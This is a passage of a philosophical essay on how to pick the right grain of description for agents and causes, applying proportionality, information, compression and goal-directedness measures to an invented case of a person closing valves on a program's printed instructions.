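Another constraint is whether agents would benefit from forming a larger one. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) represent an agent by a set of probabilities for outcomes, which are higher for the outcomes it favours. They measure how well an agent does by the average logarithm of its own probabilities, so it does better when the outcomes it favours happen more often. They prove that averaging the members' probabilities, which they compare to choosing a dictator at random, can never benefit some members without harming others. Multiplying the probabilities together and rescaling them can make every member better off, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes.

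For example, suppose Ann's probabilities for dinner are 70% Italian, 29.9% Indian and 0.1% Thai, and Ben's are the same with Indian and Thai reversed. If we multiply their probabilities for each option, take the square root and rescale, Italian rises to about 95%. Both their scores improve from −0.62 to −0.53. With only two options, the combined probability would lie between Ann's and Ben's, and at least one person's score would fall.

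This limits which combinations every member would welcome, but not necessarily which combinations are agents. An army of conscripts may act as one agent even though every conscript would rather be at home. The benefits of combining also do not always extend to a member's own parts. Lee and colleagues point out that an agent can fit well into a group while some of the agent's parts do not.

### Whether a higher level can have its own laws

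*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* sets a more demanding standard for a higher-level agent. It argues that predicting behaviour well at a coarse level is no evidence that the coarse level causes anything, and it criticises Kenton and colleagues, among others, for modelling agents from an observer's point of view. It also rejects using interventions to test whether a higher level causes changes in a lower one, because nobody can change a coarse variable without changing what it supervenes on. This objection doesn't apply to Jørgensen and colleagues' test, which translates interventions between levels instead of holding the lower level fixed. But it is a good reason not to infer that a whole has some influence its parts lack when a coarse model passes that test.

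On the paper's own account, an agent's higher level must follow a law of its own. A simplified version of its model is

next *x* = p(x, error)

next *c* = P(c),

where *x* is the state of the lower level, such as the activity of neurons, and *c* is a sequence of symbols that specifies an equation for the system to satisfy. The error is how far the system is from satisfying it, and feedback changes *x* to reduce the error. Since *x* does not determine *c*, a change in *c* can happen first and then cause a change in *x*. The paper identifies the law *P* with the "I" that starts an action. It acknowledges that how to intervene on such symbols in a real brain is unclear.

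The symbols are independent of the lower level only because the model leaves them out of that level. According to the paper, such a system can be physically built. If so, something physical must store the symbols, and they supervene on the complete physical state. A thermostat with a timer is roughly similar. The timer lowers the set temperature at night, whatever the temperature of the room, and the strip and boiler respond. The timer is independent of the strip and boiler but not of its own atoms. The two laws seem to belong to different parts of the system rather than to different levels of description.

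## The criteria applied to a person who carries out a program's answers

Most of the criteria for choosing a description come with their own examples, such as pigeons, dots, coins and mice, so it is hard to tell whether they agree. An invented case with easy arithmetic lets us apply them all to the same system.

A building has four numbered valves, each with a handle that closes it. One valve leaks, and all four are equally likely to be the leaking one. A program detects which valve is leaking and prints its number in a typeface picked at random from eight. A person reads the printout and closes the valve with that number. In 5% of cases the person slips and closes one of the other three, each equally often.

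### The number and the printed mark

Call a number in a particular typeface a mark. There are 4 × 8 = 32 possible marks, so specifying the mark takes 5 bits, while specifying the number takes 2. Someone who knows the number can predict which valve the person will close with 95% confidence, and each of the wrong valves has a probability of 1/60. The remaining uncertainty is

0.95 log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 log₂ 60 ≈ 0.37 bits.

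Without the printout, the uncertainty about which valve is closed would be 2 bits. Knowing the number reduces it to 0.37 bits, so the number carries 2 − 0.37 = 1.63 bits of information about the valve. The mark carries the same amount, because the person slips equally often in every typeface, so the number is predictively sufficient. A coarser variable that records only whether the number is in the lower half (1 or 2) or upper half (3 or 4) loses about half of the information.

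Proportionality leads to the same choice. Changing the typeface makes no difference to which valve the person closes, and changing the number does. The number also scores highest on the ratio that Gebharter and Eronen use, shared bits over the bits that specify cause and effect together:

| Variable | Bits to specify it | Bits about the valve closed | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 5 | 1.63 | 0.30 |
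| Number | 2 | 1.63 | 0.69 |
| Lower or upper half | 1 | 0.79 | 0.36 |

Some measures give the first two rows the same value. Gebharter and Eronen's measure of how much control a cause gives over its effect is 0.82 for both the mark and the number. Hoel's effective information is 1.63 bits for both, because an experimenter who tries every mark equally often also tries every number equally often. So in this case the coarser description has no more causal power than the finer one, and its advantage is less waste.

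Shalizi and Moore's *What Is a Macrostate?* measures this kind of waste in a cubic centimetre of argon. They calculate that 87% of the information in the gas's internal energy bears on its value a millisecond later. For the exact state of all the atoms, the figure is 50%, even over a nanosecond. With the valve closed, the corresponding figures are 82% for the number and 33% for the mark.

The number is also approximately a natural latent of the mark and which valve is closed. Once we know the number, the mark and the valve are independent. We can read the number off the mark exactly, and off the valve with 0.37 bits of uncertainty. By the general bound that Wentworth and Lorell prove, any other variable that makes the mark and the valve independent leaves at most 2 × 0.37 ≈ 0.73 bits of uncertainty about the number. The bound is tighter here because the mark gives the number exactly. Once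 we know such a variable, learning the valve doesn't reduce our uncertainty about the number, so the variable must leave no more uncertainty than the valve does, which is 0.37 bits. The approximation is rough, since this is almost a fifth of the number's 2 bits.

Compression gives a similar result. A verbatim list of 1,000 closures takes 2,000 bits. For someone who already has a list of the leaks, it takes a few bits to state the rule that the person closes the leaking valve, and about 366 more to specify when the person closed the wrong valve and which one it was. So the regularity is a real pattern in Dennett's sense, and describing it does not require the typefaces.

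### A typeface that is hard to read

This agreement depends on the typeface making no difference at all. Gebharter and Eronen prove that a coarse cause is at least as proportional as a finer one if every way of realising the coarse cause has the same effect, but they doubt that this is common. The condition fails if, for example, a mental state leads to a second one with probability 0.7 when it has one neural basis and 0.69 when it has another. They expect many such cases in anything as complicated as a brain.

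Suppose one of the eight typefaces is hard to read, and the person slips 12% of the time with it and 4% of the time with each of the others. The overall rate is still 5%, and the number still carries 1.63 bits. But the mark carries about 0.008 bits more than the number, so the number is no longer strictly sufficient. The coarsest variable that loses no information is the number together with whether the typeface is the hard one.

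The criteria now disagree. The new variable's proportionality is 0.57, compared with 0.69 for the number alone, because the extra detail costs more to specify than it adds. It is also a worse natural latent, since nobody can tell much about the typeface from the valve. Reading the new variable off the valve leaves 0.90 bits of uncertainty instead of 0.37. For compression, the answer depends on how long the record is. The extra detail saves about 8 bits in 1,000 closures, which may not pay for naming the hard typeface and stating a second slip rate, but it saves about 820 bits in 100,000 closures. (This assumes that whoever receives the description already has the marks.)

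Whether a difference of 0.008 bits matters depends on what someone has to decide. Anyone betting on which valve the person will close should bet on the printed number in either typeface, since it is right 88% of the time even in the hard one, so the extra information would never change the bet. But a manager who chooses the typefaces could use it to cut slips from 5% to 4%. In *Building compressed causal models of the world*, Kinney and Lombrozo found across six studies with 2,364 participants that people tended to prefer the more compressed causal description as long as the lost detail had no bearing on the decision at hand. This is evidence about how people choose a grain, and it leaves open whether strict sufficiency or proportionality is the better standard when nobody has a decision to make.

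### Copying the leak's position or wanting it stopped

Even if everyone agrees on the number of bits, they still have to choose a vocabulary. We could say that the person copies the leak's position, by turning the handle with the same number as the leaking valve, or that the person wants the leak stopped. Both descriptions predict the same closures, and both reduce the record to 366 bits plus a short rule.

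Kenton and colleagues raised this kind of problem for the method of Orseau and colleagues, which compares goals with mechanical rules. If a system can behave in only a few ways, a mechanical description of its behaviour is so short that mentioning a goal can hardly shorten it. With four leaks and four handles, there are 4⁴ = 256 fixed rules for which handle to turn for each leak. Any of them can be specified in 8 bits, so a goal can save at most 8 bits, however long the record is.

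The formula for goal-directedness that MacDermott and colleagues propose doesn't settle the matter either. It gives the same score, 1.63 bits per closure out of a possible 2, to the goal of stopping the leak and to the goal of turning the handle whose number matches the leak.

We can separate the two descriptions by changing which handle stops which leak. Suppose a plumber swaps the connections of handles 1 and 2, and those of 3 and 4, and tells the person. Someone who wants the leak stopped will read "1" and turn handle 2, and the score for stopping the leak will still be 1.63 bits. Someone who just copies the answer will turn handle 1 and stop the leak only when they slip, one time in sixty, so the score drops to 0.32 bits. Even that score is misleading, because the formula counts avoiding an outcome as well as seeking it, and the copier now nearly always leaves the leak running.

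MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes a system's behaviour only under the conditions observed. They suggest that interventions like those Kenton and colleagues use might distinguish the system's true goals from goals that merely fit the observed behaviour.

The swap rules out one mechanical description but not others. "The person turns whichever handle is connected to the leaking valve" fits the behaviour before and after the swap. To test that description, we could wear out a valve so badly that closing it does nothing, and see whether the person turns off the water main instead. If they do, a longer mechanical rule could include the main, so no single experiment shows that mechanical language is inadequate for the person. The evidence for the goal builds up over several experiments. There are 24 ways to connect four handles to four valves, so a fixed table of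 which handle to turn needs about 4.6 more bits each time the plumber changes the connections at random. "Wants the leak stopped" needs no addition as long as we know the connections, and it also covers the water main.

### Who adjusts after the swap

So far the program has been a source of numbers, but it could also be what adapts. Consider three things that might happen after the plumber swaps the handles:

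| Case | Program's rule (leak to number) | Person's rule (number to handle) | Combined rule (leak to handle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody adjusts | Same | Same | Same |
| Engineers retrain the program on outcomes | Changes | Same | Changes |
| The person overrides the program | Same | Changes | Changes |

In the first case, nobody adjusts, so the leaks continue, and the program, the person and the pair all fail the test of changed consequences. In the second, engineers reward the program when the leak stops, so it learns to print "2" when valve 1 leaks, and the person obeys as before. In the third, the program still prints "1", but the person turns handle 2.

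Someone who counts the person and the program as one unit, and records only the leak and the handle, cannot distinguish the last two cases. In both, the unit turns the right handle 95% of the time, both before and after the swap. Every measure that uses only the leak and the handle gives the same result for both cases. Someone who counts the person and the program separately sees an obvious difference, because in one case the adjustment happens in the program and in the other it happens in the person. (Kenton and colleagues would credit the adjustment in the second case to the training process rather than to the finished program.)

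These verdicts are compatible, because in the second case the pair can have adapted even though the person did not. Abel and colleagues allow that the boundary might differ in kind from the other choices that make up a frame, since moving it changes which system we are asking about. They say their argument does not depend on this, because they think the other three conditions of agency are also relative to a frame. But the change of system does make disagreements about the boundary look less serious than disagreements about whether the same system has a goal.

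The second case also doesn't show that the person is not an agent. The person kept obeying, but had no reason to do anything else because the retrained program's answers worked. To find out what the person would have done if the answers had failed, we have to stop the engineers from retraining the program and then swap the handles. Kenton and colleagues take this precaution when they test whether one rule responds to a second: they vary the second and hold all the remaining rules fixed. For the valves, this takes at least two experiments, one with the program frozen and one in which the person has to obey. The person and the program might each adapt when the other can't.

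If the person and the program adapt at once, they may undo each other's work. Suppose valve 1 leaks. The retrained program prints "2", the handle to turn, but the person thinks "2" is the leaking valve and turns handle 1, which closes valve 2 and leaves valve 1 leaking. Kenton and colleagues discuss a related case in which a human can override a program's actions, and point out that the program's best rule generally depends on how the human overrides it. If the person reliably corrects for the swap, the program does best to keep printing the number of the leaking valve. Training could therefore leave the program's rule unchanged even though the training process is sensitive to the consequences. Kenton and colleagues' procedure might also count the person and the program as one agent, as it did with the person and the robot who shared a goal.

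### A question about the logbook

Now suppose that the person also copies each printout into a logbook by hand, imitating the typeface. The person reproduces the right typeface 95% of the time and otherwise produces one of the other seven, each equally often. If we ask which typeface appears in the logbook, the number is useless. The printed typeface takes 3 bits to specify and carries 2.57 bits about the answer:

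| Variable | Proportionality for the valve closed | Proportionality for the typeface in the logbook | Proportionality for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.69 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Printed typeface | 0 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Mark | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

The other criteria change with the question in the same way. For the logbook, the printed typeface is predictively sufficient, compresses the record, and is approximately a natural latent of the mark and the typeface in the logbook. All the criteria favor the same variable for a given question, but that variable differs between the two questions. The number and the typeface are both coarser than the mark, but neither is coarser than the other, so neither is at a higher level. The mark is best for predicting the valve and the logbook together, although it includes a lot of irrelevant detail for either question alone.

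The best vocabulary can also change with what we are trying to predict. Knowing that the person wants the leak stopped helps us predict which handle they will turn after the plumber's visit, but it doesn't help us predict the typeface in the logbook. We could say that the person wants an accurate record, but that is a different goal that needs separate evidence.

Shalizi and Moore give a similar account of physics. We can describe a fluid by its density at each point or by a few quantities for the whole. Predicting the local densities requires the first description, but the second is enough for someone who wants only the totals. We have both because people ask different questions about the fluid, and neither is more objective than the other.

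We could try to avoid the dependence on a question by starting from the cause. *Mental Effects* (2024) notes that most discussions of grain start with an effect and look for the right description of its cause, and it takes up the reverse problem of starting with a cause and looking for the right description of its effect. For the printout, this still seems to require choosing a description of the cause. The number goes with the effect on the valve, the typeface goes with the entry in the logbook, and the mark goes with both.

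### The choices the criteria leave open

Even with the question fixed, each criterion requires a further choice before it can be applied. For compression, that choice is the coding scheme. As with Dennett's noisy frames, an inefficient code can hide a pattern. If the person slipped 20% of the time, a list of each slip's position and the valve closed by mistake would take about 2,310 bits per 1,000 closures, more than the verbatim list, while an efficient code would take about 1,039. The choice of what information to treat as given matters even more. Someone who has the closures but not the leaks can't compress the closures at all, because each valve is equally likely every time.

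Anyone judging predictions has to limit how much measurement and calculation they allow. The number is sufficient only because we treat the person's slips as random. Dennett's Martians, who could follow every particle in the person's arm, might foresee each slip and recover the missing 0.37 bits. For them the number would be a convenient but imperfect summary, as it is for us when one typeface is hard to read.

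Proportionality requires a range of alternatives. If the program could print only "4" in the first typeface or "2" in the second, the mark, the number and the typeface would each carry the same information about the valve, and the test could not distinguish them. The probabilities of the alternatives matter too. In *Measuring causal specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues show that a cause's specificity is well defined only given a probability distribution over its states. Suppose valve 1 accounts for 97% of the leaks and each of the others for 1%. The person responds to every number exactly as before, but the number now carries only about 0.15 bits about which valve the person closes, because anyone would guess valve 1 without the printout.

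Which natural latents we find depends on which observables we choose. If we observe the mark and the valve, the number summarises what they have in common. If we instead observe the printed typeface and the valve, they have nothing in common, and the only natural latent is a constant. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes the observables are already agreed on, so the person in the basement can't use it to decide whether to watch the valves or the typefaces.
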